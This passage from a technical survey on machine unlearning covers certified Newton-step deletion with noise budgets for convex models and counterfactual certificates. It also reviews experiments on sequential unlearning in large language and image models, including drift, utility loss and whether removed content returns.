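a standard rule that *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma* also uses. With the same ε and δ, σ is about 8.7 times Δ. A difference of 0.001 needs noise of about 0.0087, and a weight of 0.001 could then easily be noise. A larger leftover error needs more noise, which makes the model less accurate.

### The Newton step and the gradient residual

Guo and colleagues developed their method for linear models, such as logistic regression, with a penalty on large weights. The loss of such a model has a single minimum, where the gradients of all the training examples add up to zero. If the developer deletes some examples, the gradient on the remaining data is minus the gradient of the deleted ones. A Newton step divides this by the curvature of the loss to estimate where the new minimum is:

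new weights = old weights + H⁻¹ × (gradient of the deleted examples)

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, computed on the remaining data.

Suppose a model has one weight w, the training data are the numbers 1, 2 and 6, and each number x contributes ½(w − x)² to the loss. Training sets w to the average, 3. To delete the 6, the developer computes its gradient, 3 − 6 = −3, divides it by the curvature of the other two terms, 2, and adds the result to w. The new weight is 3 − 3/2 = 1.5, the average of 1 and 2. The step is exact because the curvature is the same everywhere. Guo and colleagues point out that the step is exact for all least-squares regression, which therefore needs no noise.

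In logistic regression the curvature changes as the weights move, so the step slightly misses the minimum. The gradient residual, which is the gradient on the remaining data at the new weights, measures the miss. It is zero only at the retrained model. If the loss has a curvature of at least μ in every direction, then

distance from the retrain ≤ length of the gradient residual / μ

If the residual is 0.02 and μ is 0.1, the model is within 0.02/0.1 = 0.2 of the one that full retraining would produce, and we can compute this bound without retraining. None of the proxies used for large models, such as the size of the weight change, gives such a bound.

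Guo and colleagues add the noise during the original training, as a random linear term b·w in the loss. If unlearning leaves a residual u, the weights exactly minimize the loss with b − u in place of b. When u is short compared with the noise, b and b − u are almost equally likely, so an observer can't tell whether the weights are an approximate solution for b or an exact solution for b − u.

### A budget for removals

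For the next removal, Guo and colleagues treat the current weights as the exact minimum of a slightly tilted loss. Each removal adds its own residual to the existing one. The length of the combined residual is at most the sum of the separate lengths, so after T removals it is at most T times the bound for a single removal. This is the recursion for D with a = 1, applied to a worst case.

The noise determines how large the total may become. For noise with standard deviation σ, the limit is

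budget = σ × ε/c, where c = √(2 ln(1.5/δ))

The developer computes an upper bound on the residual that each removal adds and keeps a running total of these bounds. If the next removal would take the total over the budget, the developer must retrain from scratch on the remaining data, with new noise and the total reset to zero.

Suppose the budget is 1 and each removal uses 0.004 of it. The developer can make 250 removals, and the next request forces a retrain. At 500 deletion requests a year, the developer would retrain about every six months, although a different interval may be cheaper. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, a budget of 1 requires a σ of about 4.4. Doubling σ would double the number of removals allowed, but the model would be less accurate from the start.

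In a test on photographs of scenes, Guo and colleagues accepted a drop in accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%, which let them make more than 10,000 removals before retraining. Each removal took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for retraining. The amount a removal adds to the error bound also varies between examples. In a model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 8s, oddly shaped digits had the most influence on the weights and were the hardest to remove.

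The error bound can also cover errors from other sources. Earlier researchers had extended the method to graphs, networks of linked records where one deletion also changes the features of neighbouring records. Yi and Wei (2024), in *Scalable and Certifiable Graph Unlearning*, made this practical for graphs with more than a billion links. Recomputing all the features of such a graph took almost two hours, so Yi and Wei approximated the features and included the extra error in the bound. Removing 5,000 links then took 20 seconds.

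Removing many examples in one batch is less accurate in the worst case than removing them one by one. The bound for m removals grows in proportion to m for separate removals, but roughly in proportion to m² for a single batch. If one removal uses 0.004 of the budget, ten separate removals use 0.04 and a batch of ten uses about 0.4, so the third batch would force a retrain. A batch needs a longer step, and the program computes the curvature only once, at the old weights. Sequential removal is the better approximation here because each step uses fresh curvature, whereas for model edits the batch result was the standard that sequential methods tried to match.

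A bound can be far larger than the error it limits. In Guo and colleagues' plots for the handwritten digits, the worst-case bounds were several orders of magnitude above bounds computed from the actual data, and even those were far above the true residual. With the tighter bounds, the total for batches of ten grew roughly linearly rather than quadratically as in the worst case. Once the budget is used up, the guarantee no longer applies and the developer has to retrain to keep the certificate, even though the model may still be very close to the retrained one.

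### Newton steps that correct inherited error

The running total grows because Guo and colleagues' step uses only the gradient of the deleted examples. This is correct if the model starts at its minimum, but it no longer does after the first removal. In the three-number example, suppose earlier approximations have left the weight at 3.2 instead of 3. The gradient of the 6 is then −2.8, and the step gives 3.2 − 1.4 = 1.8, while the correct value is 1.5. The error has grown from 0.2 to 0.3 because the leftover gradient of 0.6 is now divided by two numbers instead of three.

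A Newton step that uses the whole gradient on the remaining data removes the old error as well. At 3.2, that gradient is 2.2 + 1.2 = 3.4, and 3.2 − 3.4/2 = 1.5, the exact answer. *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* analyses long series of such steps. When the curvature varies, a step doesn't remove the error completely, but close to the minimum it roughly squares it:

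new distance from the retrain ≤ b × (old distance)²

With b = 1, a distance of 0.1 becomes 0.01 after one step and 0.0001 after two. The old distance includes both the inherited error and the shift in the target caused by the new deletion. In the recursion for D, a is close to zero, and the error levels off at about what a single deletion would leave. However, the developer has to go through all the remaining data at every request.

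The number of steps depends on what the developer keeps and what the certificate has to cover:

| What the developer keeps | What the certificate covers | Newton steps per deletion |
|---|---|---|
| An unpublished model without noise | Each release separately | 1 |
| An unpublished model without noise | The whole series of releases | 2 |
| Only the published, noisy model | Each release separately | 2 |
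| Only the published, noisy model | The whole series of releases | 3 |

A certificate for the whole series protects against someone who saves and compares every release. For a given leftover error, the required noise grows with the square root of the number of releases, so 300 releases need about 17 times as much noise as one. The extra Newton step reduces the leftover error, which keeps the noise tolerable.

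Keeping an unpublished copy takes less computation, but the copy may contain traces of deleted data that no certificate covers. A developer who keeps only the published model must start each deletion from weights that include the last release's noise. The paper tested this on a logistic regression model with 300 weights and 1,200 training examples, deleting 300 examples one at a time. Under the strictest setting, the model at the start of the last deletion was on average about 3,350 times the allowed distance from the retrained model. One step reduced this to 139 times, and the final model was at 0.03 times. Almost all of the computation went into removing noise added to the previous release.

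The final distances are small partly because the program checks every result. It measures the gradient after each step, and if the gradient is still too large after the allotted steps, it runs ordinary gradient descent until the gradient is small enough. In a harder test, 14 of 3,000 deletions needed this fallback. The Newton method still used less than a hundredth of the arithmetic that gradient descent alone needed.

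The check removes the need to keep a running total of worst-case errors. Because the program adds fresh noise after measuring the gradient, the certificate can be based on the current model's error. The check is also stronger than the innovation test for filters, which misses a constant sensor bias. When the loss has a minimum curvature μ > 0, any model that differs from the retrained one has a nonzero gradient, which the check detects.

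The certificate covers only the released models. An outsider who could see how long each update took, or whether the fallback had run, might learn more about the deleted data. The proof also assumes that the examples resemble random draws from one population and that the order of deletion doesn't depend on them.

### A different reference for each request

These certificates all use a model retrained on the remaining data as the reference. *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (Benarroch, Atif and Cappé, 2026) calls this the cumulative-deletion reference and proposes another. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe ask a company, in that order, to delete their data. For Chloe's request, the cumulative-deletion reference is a model trained without data from any of the three. The counterfactual reference is the model the company would have if it had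 never held Chloe's data. The company would have trained on everyone else's data, including Ana's and Ben's, and then unlearned Ana's and Ben's data with the same approximate method.

Benarroch and colleagues argue that under the cumulative-deletion reference, noise or computing time must grow with the number of requests, because each request moves the reference further from the original training data. The Newton results suggest that this growth may not be necessary under stricter assumptions about the data, since both the noise and the number of steps stay fixed in the first and third rows of the table.

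Comparing a model with the counterfactual reference can miss drift. Both histories contain the same approximate removals of Ana and Ben, so both models may drift in the same way. The certificate protects Chloe, but it doesn't bound the distance between the company's model and a clean retrain. Benarroch and colleagues note that the separate certificates for Ana, Ben and Chloe don't combine into one.

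They limit the damage to performance with a separate theorem. Their method, CoSU, responds to each request with K gradient steps on the remaining data, adding noise at each step. Every step reduces the distance from the minimum to a share c of what it was, apart from the noise. The extra loss compared with the best model for the remaining data is then, after r requests, at most

c^(Kr) × E₀ + B × c^(2K)/(1 − c^K) × (g²/(1 − c^K) + p × h²)

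E₀ is a bound on the extra loss after the original training, g is the largest number of records in a request, and p is the number of weights. B depends on the loss function, and h rises with g and with the strictness of the certificate. The first term fades as requests accumulate, and the second doesn't depend on r, so the bound levels off at a plateau, with a = c^K. In the main experiment c was about 0.98, so five steps leave 91% of an old error and 51 steps leave 36%. The noise part of the plateau is about 1/42 as large with 51 steps as with five.

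The experiment used the digits from FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters that records who wrote each one. A pretrained network turned the images into features, and Benarroch and colleagues trained a logistic regression on 279,306 images from 2,480 writers. They then processed 100 requests, each to delete all of one writer's images, with ε = 0.5. Before the first request, the model without noise was 88.4% accurate.

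| Method | Steps per request | Average accuracy (%) | Worst accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact retraining | 200 | 88.3 (after the last request) | |
| CoSU | 51 | 87.4 | 86.6 |
| CoSU | 31 | 85.9 | 84.1 |
| CoSU | 15 | 83.6 | 80.3 |
| CoSU | 5 | 81.0 | 77.4 |
| Noise in training only, at most 34 images per writer | 0 | 79.6 | 79.6 |
| Noise in training only, all images | 0 | 76.6 | 76.6 |

Retraining without 100 writers' data hardly changed accuracy, so nearly all of the lost accuracy comes from the noise added to hide an imperfect deletion. Five steps leave more to hide and so require more noise. The method also reuses the noise that earlier requests left in the weights. Without this reuse, accuracy at five steps fell to 62.1%.

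The last two rows use differential privacy, which adds enough noise in training that no one person's data can noticeably affect the model. The company then doesn't have to do anything when someone leaves, but the noise makes every release worse, and the company has to decide in advance how many records one person may have.

Benarroch and colleagues also compared how much computation their method and two older ones needed for 50 requests to delete one record each. Descent-to-Delete takes ordinary gradient steps and then adds noise to the result. Langevin unlearning adds noise at every step, both in training and in unlearning. All three methods kept an accuracy of about 88.5%. A full retrain took 610 steps.

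| Method | Steps per request | Total cost, in retrains |
|---|---|---|
| CoSU | 5 | 0.4 |
| Descent-to-Delete | 339 to 344 | 28.1 |
| Langevin unlearning | 1 at first, 24,681 at the end | 1,053 |

From the third request, Langevin unlearning took more computation than retraining. The increase comes from the method's proof and doesn't show that its models were getting worse. The proof compares models with a measure whose "order" sets how much weight rare outcomes get, and the bound for each request uses the previous request's bound at twice the order. Gradient steps reduce the bound slowly at high orders, so the number of steps needed to satisfy the proof keeps rising.

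The comparison isn't entirely fair to the older methods, since they certify closeness to a model retrained without any of the deleted data. Descent-to-Delete was also more accurate when each request covered a whole writer, at 88.5% against 87.2% for CoSU with 51 steps. However, when handling a request takes more than half the work of a retrain, many developers would simply retrain.

### Dependent requests

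The counterfactual reference leaves everyone else's requests unchanged, which makes sense only if those requests would have happened anyway. If a company's staff all leave a service together, one person's absence from the data would have changed the other requests too. Someone could then learn about that person from the number of requests, without looking at the model.

Splitting one person's data over several requests causes a similar problem. Benarroch and colleagues tested this with an artificial user whose data were 16 copies of one wrongly labelled image. They ran the whole procedure 1,024 times with this user and 1,024 times without, and measured how well an attacker who could see the final weights could tell the two sets of runs apart. They expressed the result as the distance, in standard deviations, between two bell curves that would be equally hard to tell apart. Each request had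 a certificate for 0.30 on this scale.

| Requests used to delete the user | Measured leakage |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 0.91 |

With eight requests, the leakage was three times the certified level, although every request met its own certificate. The reference for each request still includes the user's other images, so none of the eight certificates covers all of the user's images together. For an ordinary writer, the measured leakage stayed below 0.15 however the researchers split the data. The failure may therefore be rare, but a certificate is supposed to cover the worst case.

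The remedy is to treat a person's requests as one. If the requests arrive at different times, the company can certify them jointly, but this takes more noise. For a long series of equal requests, the noise rises by a factor of 1/(1 − c^K). With the constants from the main experiment, this factor is about 1.6 for K = 51 steps and 10.6 for K = 5. The company also has to know which requests come from the same person, and it may not if someone has used several accounts.

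### Requests that depend on the released model

People often ask a company to delete their data because of something its model generated about them. Most certificates do not cover such requests. Benarroch and colleagues assume that requests are independent of the released models, and *Error Accumulation* leaves dependent requests to future work.

In Guo and colleagues' method, the company draws the noise once, before training, and the proof assumes that the deleted example is fixed in advance. But someone who studies the released model can choose which examples to delete based on how the noise affected it. The deletions are then no longer independent of the noise that is supposed to hide them. Drawing fresh noise for every release, as the Newton method does, reduces this problem.

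Fresh noise doesn't prevent leaks that would occur even if the model were retrained from scratch. Suppose the assistant reveals part of Ana's medical history, and Ben asks the company to delete his data because he saw it. Ana then asks for deletion too. The company retrains from scratch on the remaining data, so the new model contains nothing from either of them. But anyone who can tell that Ben's data are missing, and knows why he might have left, has learned something about Ana. Making an unlearned model indistinguishable from the retrained one therefore doesn't prevent this leak.

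The counterfactual reference is also a problem here. If the company had never held Ana's data, its model would have given different answers, and Ben might have stayed. So a history without Ana's data but with Ben's request may not be what would have happened.

Certificates for single releases also assume that the company withdraws the old model when it publishes the new one. Otherwise an attacker can compare the two and look for what changed. A company that has let people download its weights can't withdraw them, so it would need a certificate for the whole series.

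### Deleting from a model that keeps learning

Deletion requests can also arrive while a model is still learning new tasks, the case that *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma* analyses. Training on each task includes a penalty, with strength λ, on distance from the previous weights. As the model learns more tasks, old ones lose influence. The bound on a task's influence is multiplied, for every later task, by

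ρ = λ/(λ + μ)

where μ is the smallest curvature of the loss. With λ = 1 and μ = 0.25, ρ is 0.8, and ten more tasks reduce the bound to 11% of its first value. The company could then leave the weights alone and add only enough noise to cover what remains. If the loss curves downwards in some direction, μ is negative. With μ = −0.2, ρ is 1.25, and the bound grows ninefold over ten tasks.

A more accurate method stores the curvature and the change in weights for each task. When a deletion request arrives, it uses them to estimate how the deleted task affected everything learned afterwards. This works best when each request concerns tasks learned since the last deletion. If a request concerns an older task, the method also has to adjust the correction made in the earlier deletion, which assumed that task was still there. Both corrections are approximate, and their errors add up.

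In a test with 30 image-recognition tasks, deleting the same tasks in this order left about twice the error. Order therefore affects approximate deletion as well as training. Delaying deletion requests wouldn't solve the problem, because the company can't choose how old the data in a request will be.

In the awkward order, the stored-curvature method took 269 seconds, compared with 951 for retraining, and left an error of 0.0087, compared with 0.0835 when the weights were left unchanged. Storing only the diagonal of each curvature matrix cut peak memory from 5.7 to 1.1 gigabytes and raised the error only to 0.0094. In the test that set the noise, the proven bound was 0.022 and the actual error was 0.004, so the published model had more than five times as much noise as it needed.

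### What doesn't carry over to large networks

All the tested models are small. In the 30-task experiment, the trainable part had about 420,000 weights and sat on top of a pretrained image network. Three parts of the theory fail or become impractical for a large language model.

Convexity is the first assumption to fail for deep networks. Their loss has many local minima, and the gradient is close to zero at all of them, so a small gradient on the remaining data no longer shows that the model is close to one retrained without the deleted data. It may be near a different minimum, perhaps one that training reached only because of the deleted data.

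The developer also needs the remaining data and enough time to process it. A retrain on FEMNIST takes 200 passes through the data, so five steps take 2.5% of the compute of a retrain. Pretraining a language model often involves only about one pass through most of the text, so computing a single exact gradient on that text would take roughly as much compute as pretraining again. Estimating the gradient from random samples would take much less compute, but Benarroch and colleagues' proof doesn't cover that.

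The noise depends on constants such as the minimum curvature and the largest possible gradient. A developer can calculate these from the formula in logistic regression, but nobody knows usable values for a deep network. The total noise required also grows with the number of weights, and the noise term in the plateau formula is proportional to that number.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, tried to extend the Newton step to networks without assuming convexity. They add a constant λ to the curvature so that it is positive in every direction, and they limit the length of the weight vector to C. The basic form of their bound on the distance from the retrain is

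2C(MC + λ)/(λ + λ_min)

where M limits how fast the curvature changes and λ_min is the smallest curvature. As λ grows, this approaches 2C, which is simply the largest possible distance between any two models that obey the limit. A large λ also shrinks the Newton step almost to nothing. The bound becomes tighter while the method does less.

In their measurements on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, raising λ from 0 to 10,000 lowered the bound from 35,078 to 43.8 but barely changed the actual distance, which went from 26.5 to 26.2. An almost non-existent step left the model no further from the retrain than a full step did, so the full step was probably not bringing it closer. With a bound of 43.8, the standard noise rule at ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.0001 would add noise with a standard deviation of about 380 to every weight, which would make the network useless.

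The published models kept their accuracy, so they can't have had that much noise. Zhang and colleagues treated the smoothness constants as adjustable settings, as earlier work had, and they acknowledge that this makes the certified level imprecise. On CIFAR-10, the unlearned network scored 87.8% on the deleted images, compared with 88.0% for the original network and 82.7% for the one retrained without them. On photographs of house numbers, it scored 93.7%, closer to the retrained network's 93.1% than to the original's 94.5%.

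They also prove that the same bound holds after any number of requests. For a convex model, this would be strong evidence that errors don't accumulate. Here, the bound depends on the limit C and not on what the developer deletes, so it would stay constant even if errors did accumulate.

A more dependable approach is to certify only a small part of the system. Guo and colleagues used a language model trained on public text as a feature extractor and fitted a logistic regression to film reviews. Removing a review took 0.07 seconds, compared with 61.5 seconds for retraining, and the certificate was valid because the reviews were not used to train the language model. If the feature extractor is also trained on private data, the developer can train it with differential privacy and add its ε to that of the final layer. In classifying house numbers with a total ε of about 0.1, this method reached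 71.2% accuracy, compared with 22.7% when the whole network had to meet the guarantee without any removal step.

A company could use this arrangement for data it collects after pretraining, such as ratings used to train a spam filter on top of its language model. It doesn't help with personal data in the pretraining text, because that data has influenced every layer the certificate doesn't cover.

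## Sequential unlearning of large models without a proof

To remove the influence of personal data in the pretraining text, developers have to use methods that come without a proof. Only experiments can show how these methods behave over a long series of requests, and few experiments compare the result with a retrained model.

### Gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation

When a logistic regression model is trained by gradient ascent, each example changes the weights in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. This factor is 0.1 when p is 0.9 and 0.9 when p is 0.1, so the effect is strongest for examples the model has already forgotten. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the examples overlap little, the gradient never falls below a positive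 constant, so the weights keep changing until the developer stops the run.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) weakens the push as the model forgets. From the loss that Ren and colleagues give in their survey, each gradient-ascent step is multiplied by

2rᵝ/(1 + rᵝ)

where r is the passage's current probability divided by its probability under a reference model, and β is a constant. With β = 1, the factor is 1 at the start and 0.02 once the probability has fallen to a hundredth of its first value.

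In a series of requests, the effect of NPO depends on the reference model. If the developer always uses the original model, r is already small for a passage that earlier requests have suppressed, so NPO changes the weights only slightly. If the developer uses the model left by the last request, r starts at 1 again and NPO suppresses the passage at full strength.

Developers usually add a retaining term to either method. This term either trains the model on some retained text in the ordinary way or penalizes KL divergence from a reference model's predictions on that text.

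The retaining term corrects old errors less reliably than the certified Newton step, which uses the gradient on all the remaining data. For a large language model, that gradient takes too much compute, so the developer uses only a sample of the data. If earlier requests have damaged the model's Portuguese and the sample is all in English, nothing in the loss directly repairs the damage. In the recursion for D, a may be below 1 for abilities that the sample covers and about 1 for the rest. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) adds that the pool of retained data shrinks with every request.

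### A series of 300 requests

In *FIT to Forget*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) used gradient ascent on Llama-3-8B for 100 requests in a row. Accuracy on both the forget set and the retain set fell rapidly within about 25 requests, whereas a single pass had little effect. Only the drop on the forget set was intended. This comparison doesn't show whether the damage to the retain set came from working in sequence or simply from forgetting more.

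They also ran series of 300 requests, using 600 synthetic documents that contained invented personal details, imitation research papers and code, and misinformation. Each request deleted one document. The reference was the same pretrained model, fine-tuned only on the documents to be kept. To compare the two models on retained documents, Xu and colleagues combined answer probability, word overlap and token accuracy into one number R, and computed

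score = 1 − |R/R_ref − 1|, or 0 if this is negative

If the reference has an R of 0.8 and the unlearned model 0.6, the score is 0.75. The table gives the scores for Llama-3-8B and its final accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Method | 60 requests | 120 | 180 | 240 | 300 | MMLU after 300 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 24.4 |
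| Gradient ascent + training on retained data | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 62.2 |
| NPO | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 58.4 |
| NPO + KL penalty | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 61.2 |
| ALKN (Wuerkaixi and colleagues' method) | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 62.2 |
| FIT (Xu and colleagues' method) | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 65.6 |
| Reference | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 66.0 |

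Not every method declined steadily. NPO kept getting worse when used alone, but stayed at around 0.6 to 0.7 with a KL penalty. Under gradient ascent with training on retained data, the model lost almost all its memory of the retained documents within 60 requests, then recovered part of it. The recovery may be somewhat misleading, because the set of retained documents shrank from 540 to 300 between the first and last columns.

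The speed of collapse also depends on the model. Under plain gradient ascent, Qwen3-14B still scored 0.68 after 60 requests and 0.27 after 120, and reached zero by 180.

The reference is weaker than a clean retrain because it repeats only the fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues also estimated the references for intermediate stages by interpolation, and they warn that such proxies may not behave like true retrains. Gradient ascent clearly failed, even without comparison to a reference. Its score of 24.4% on a four-choice test is no better than guessing, and the model could no longer solve any of the school mathematics problems in another test. The reference solved 59% of them.

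### The same requests in sequence and separately

Wuerkaixi and colleagues made a better-controlled comparison. They divided 20 of TOFU's invented authors into five groups and unlearned them with NPO plus training on retained data. In one condition they unlearned the groups one after another, and in the other they started from the original model for each group. They adjusted the learning rates so that both conditions reached a similar level of forgetting.

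Each deletion reduced the sequential model's utility more than it reduced the original model's, and the difference grew along the series. In a further test, the researchers unlearned all the groups so far in one joint run, again to the same level of forgetting, and utility fell only mildly. The joint test is the better evidence about the effect of sequence, because the sequential and jointly unlearned models have forgotten the same authors.

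The utility score of a smaller model, Phi-1.5, started at 0.524 and fell by 0.041, 0.035, 0.066, 0.073 and 0.125 over five successive deletions, even though Wuerkaixi and colleagues halved the learning rate after each one. The losses mostly grew, which suggests a > 1 in the recursion for D, but five deletions are too few to be sure of the pattern.

They attribute the growing losses partly to what they call cascading degradation. By the time the program reached a group of authors, the model was already much less likely to answer questions about them correctly. The program still applied the full procedure to that group and so removed more than necessary.

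A proposition about logistic regression supports this explanation. Suppose a model unlearns two sets of examples by gradient ascent, and each example in the second set resembles a partner with the same label in the first. Then

change in sequence > change alone + T × C × √n

Both changes happen while the model unlearns the second set. Their size is how much they alter the model's outputs on that set. T is the number of steps, n is the number of examples, and C is a positive constant that depends on the data.

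The cause is the factor 1 − p. Suppose a model has one weight, and p is 0.9 for an example that someone wants deleted. Five steps of size 1 lower the weight by 0.61. If a related request has already lowered p to 0.5, the same five steps lower the weight by 3.68, or six times as much.

But the proposition assumes a fixed number of steps. A developer who stops as soon as p reaches 0.1 would need a smaller change when starting from 0.5 than from 0.9. The proposition is therefore a reason not to use the same recipe for every request, but it doesn't show that related requests must do extra damage. Stopping early requires testing, before and during each pass, what the model still remembers.

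Another experiment suggests that similarity between requests matters. Wuerkaixi and colleagues alternated between unlearning news articles and Harry Potter books. Unlearning the first book reduced general ability less than unlearning a book that followed another book. The losses became large again with the second batch of news.

These experiments measure loss of ability, mostly relative to the original model. Only TOFU's forget-quality score used a retrained model for comparison, and it covers only the deleted authors. By the fifth deletion, gradient ascent with training on retained data had the best forget quality of the standard methods, but its utility had fallen to 0.08. A developer who relied on the forget-quality score would have chosen a nearly useless model.

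### Sequential and simultaneous unlearning at equal numbers of steps

Sequential unlearning may also take more training steps in total, which alone could move the weights further. Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, using a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion. They removed 12 artistic styles or 12 kinds of object, either one at a time or simultaneously. In the simultaneous condition, they returned to the pretrained weights at every request and unlearned all the concepts requested so far.

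The sequential model remained unable to draw the removed concepts, as intended, but it soon lost the ability to draw others. After 12 removals it no longer produced meaningful images. Its weights moved further from the pretrained weights with each request. When concepts were removed simultaneously, the distance stayed nearly constant, and was about the same for many concepts as for one.

In the controlled comparison, Lee and colleagues stopped each run once the model failed 99% of the time to produce the removed concepts. After six concepts, the sequential and simultaneous models had both used 2,100 steps, but the sequential model had drifted much further. The step counts match only at six concepts; after five, the sequential model had used 1,900 steps and the simultaneous one 1,300. Lee and colleagues don't know what keeps drift low in simultaneous unlearning.

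They connect drift to lost ability through a bound on the change in loss for the retained concepts:

change in loss ≤ G × drift + ½ × H × drift²

G is the size of the gradient at the pretrained weights, and H is the largest curvature there. The formula gives an upper limit on damage, so a large drift allows for damage without proving that any occurred. The evidence of damage comes from the drawings, and the study had no retrained model for comparison.

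### How much drift does forgetting need?

In *Not Every Change Is Necessary*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2026) asked whether a developer can reverse some of the change that unlearning causes in a model without bringing back the removed knowledge. They call the reversible part recoverable drift. They measure behavioural drift as the average KL divergence from the original model on a fixed set of texts unrelated to the deletion.

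They define forgetting by a separate test. For each fact, they compare the per-token probability of the answer after a question about the fact and after a similar control question without the relevant link. The fact counts as forgotten if the ratio of the first probability to the second falls to half its original value or less. For example, if the answer tokens were originally eight times as probable after the first question as after the control, they must now be at most four times as probable.

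The method first edits the weights so that the model passes the forgetting test. It then repairs the model by training it to bring its predictions on unrelated text closer to the original model's. It accepts a repair step only if the model still passes the test and the behavioural drift has fallen.

The experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology and cybersecurity. A model with no knowledge of these subjects should score 25%, the same as random guessing.

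| Model | Hazardous knowledge (%) | General knowledge, MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.0 | 68.4 |
| After the edits, without repair | 29.2 | 57.9 |
| After repair with the forgetting test | 29.0 | 63.8 |
| After repair without the forgetting test | 44.6 | 64.8 |

The edits lowered general knowledge by 10.5 points, and the repair restored 5.9 of them without reducing forgetting, so more than half of the damage was unnecessary. The remaining 4.6 points may be an unavoidable effect of forgetting, or a better repair might recover some of them.

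Dropping the forgetting test gained only one more point of general knowledge and brought back about half of the hazardous knowledge that the edits had removed. Repairing a model towards the original is risky, even with texts that don't mention the deleted knowledge, because the original still contains that knowledge.

Chen and colleagues also repaired models produced by other unlearning methods. The repairs generally reduced the change inside the network and left the amount of forgetting roughly the same, but the gain in ability varied between methods.

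These results use the original model as the reference throughout, so they don't measure the distance from a retrained model. They also come from a single deletion rather than a series. Repairing the model after every request might reduce old errors, but the repaired model would have to be tested to see whether all the earlier deletions still hold.

### The return of removed content

After unlearning, a model may still contain knowledge that no longer appears in its outputs. Ren and colleagues distinguish removal, which eliminates the knowledge from the weights, from suppression, which only stops the model from using it. They cite growing evidence that many methods meant for removal behave more like suppression. A later patch can accidentally restore knowledge that was only suppressed.

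Chen and colleagues fine-tuned several unlearned models for 32 steps on harmless data. Their method kept 70% of its forgetting score, and a version without the forgetting test during repair kept 48%. Attention smoothing kept only 17%, although *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* reports that it balanced forgetting and utility best among the methods compared over a series of TOFU requests. A series of deletions tests whether a method can keep removing content, but gives little information about whether other training will restore that content.

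Some of what returns might be facts that any capable model could infer from related text. A retrained model given the same 32 steps would be a useful control, because it would show how much could be inferred this way.

Compressing a model by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits, can also restore deleted content. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.49 and quantisation then rounds it to the nearest tenth, both values become 0.5 and the change is lost. Small changes are the easiest to lose this way, so limiting drift too strictly may leave deletions easy to undo. Xu and colleagues describe the same trade-off between risking model collapse and leaving deleted content easy to recover.

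In tests on Llama-3-8B, FIT had the best forgetting score after compression to four bits per weight and after further training on a mixture of retained and unrelated text. Other methods did as well or better when the further training used only retained text or only unrelated text. Models that gradient ascent had already ruined stayed near zero throughout, so their results are weak evidence of whether the deletion was secure.

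Lee and colleagues gradually moved the weights of image models from the pretrained model to the unlearned one. They found that pictures of a removed concept stayed almost the same until a certain point, when the concept suddenly disappeared. If a later patch moves the weights back past that point, the concept could return just as suddenly. A company should therefore retest old deletions after every later patch, including those unrelated to deletion.

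### Methods for slowing the decline

ALKN reverses the usual procedure by training a copy of the model to fit the forget set better, then subtracting a multiple of that weight change from the original model. It sets weaker training targets for passages the model has partly unlearned, directs updates for different deletion requests towards different weights, and makes smaller updates to weights that earlier requests changed. After five deletions, Phi-1.5's utility had fallen only from 0.524 to 0.453, and the last two deletions each lowered it by less than 0.005.

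Results were worse over longer series of requests. In Xu and colleagues' test, ALKN's score on retained documents fell at every stage, from 0.80 to 0.62. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) also found that ALKN couldn't maintain both forgetting and utility as requests accumulated. Changing different weights for each request doesn't keep the effects separate, because all the weights contribute to the same outputs. The paper proposes projecting each update so that, to a first approximation, it doesn't disturb earlier deletions.

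FIT chooses among several unlearning methods according to how strongly the model reacts to a request, and updates only the most relevant quarter of the layers. When this choice of method was removed, its score on retained documents after 300 requests fell from 0.71 to 0.07. FIT also skips parts of a request that closely resemble earlier ones and seem to add little. This reduces repeated updates in the same direction, but a company would have to be sure it could lawfully leave part of a requested deletion undone.

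Lee and colleagues tried several additions to existing methods. One penalises distance from the model left by the previous request, which slows drift but doesn't pull the weights back towards the original. Another removes any part of an update that would disturb closely related concepts. This helped most with concepts of the same kind as the one removed (other styles after removing a style, or other objects after removing an object), which had degraded the most.

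A method can preserve utility by forgetting less. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) tested four successive requests to delete news articles. With SimNPO, a variant of NPO, the score for retained knowledge fell by 37%, from 0.475 to 0.298. Adding a term that separates the model's internal representations of deleted and retained text limited the fall to 3%. But the forgetting score fell from 0.839 to 0.604 with the added term, while it rose from 0.556 to 1.000 with SimNPO alone, so the two methods ended with similar overall scores. With a weaker version of the term, the score for retained knowledge fell by 87%.

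*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) provides the best evidence against inevitable drift. It deleted 400 TOFU examples in five rounds of 80 and compared the result with a model retrained without them. After every round, the unlearned model's answers overlapped with the deleted answers about as much as the retrained model's did, and performance on retained examples stayed reasonable. However, five rounds is a short series, and overlap in wording can miss differences in the probabilities the models assign to answers.

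| Study | Longest series | Main reference |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 300 documents | Model fine-tuned without the deleted documents, partly interpolated |
| Lee and colleagues | 12 styles or objects | Pretrained model |
| Wuerkaixi and colleagues | 7 sets of text | Original model, with a retrain for one forgetting score |
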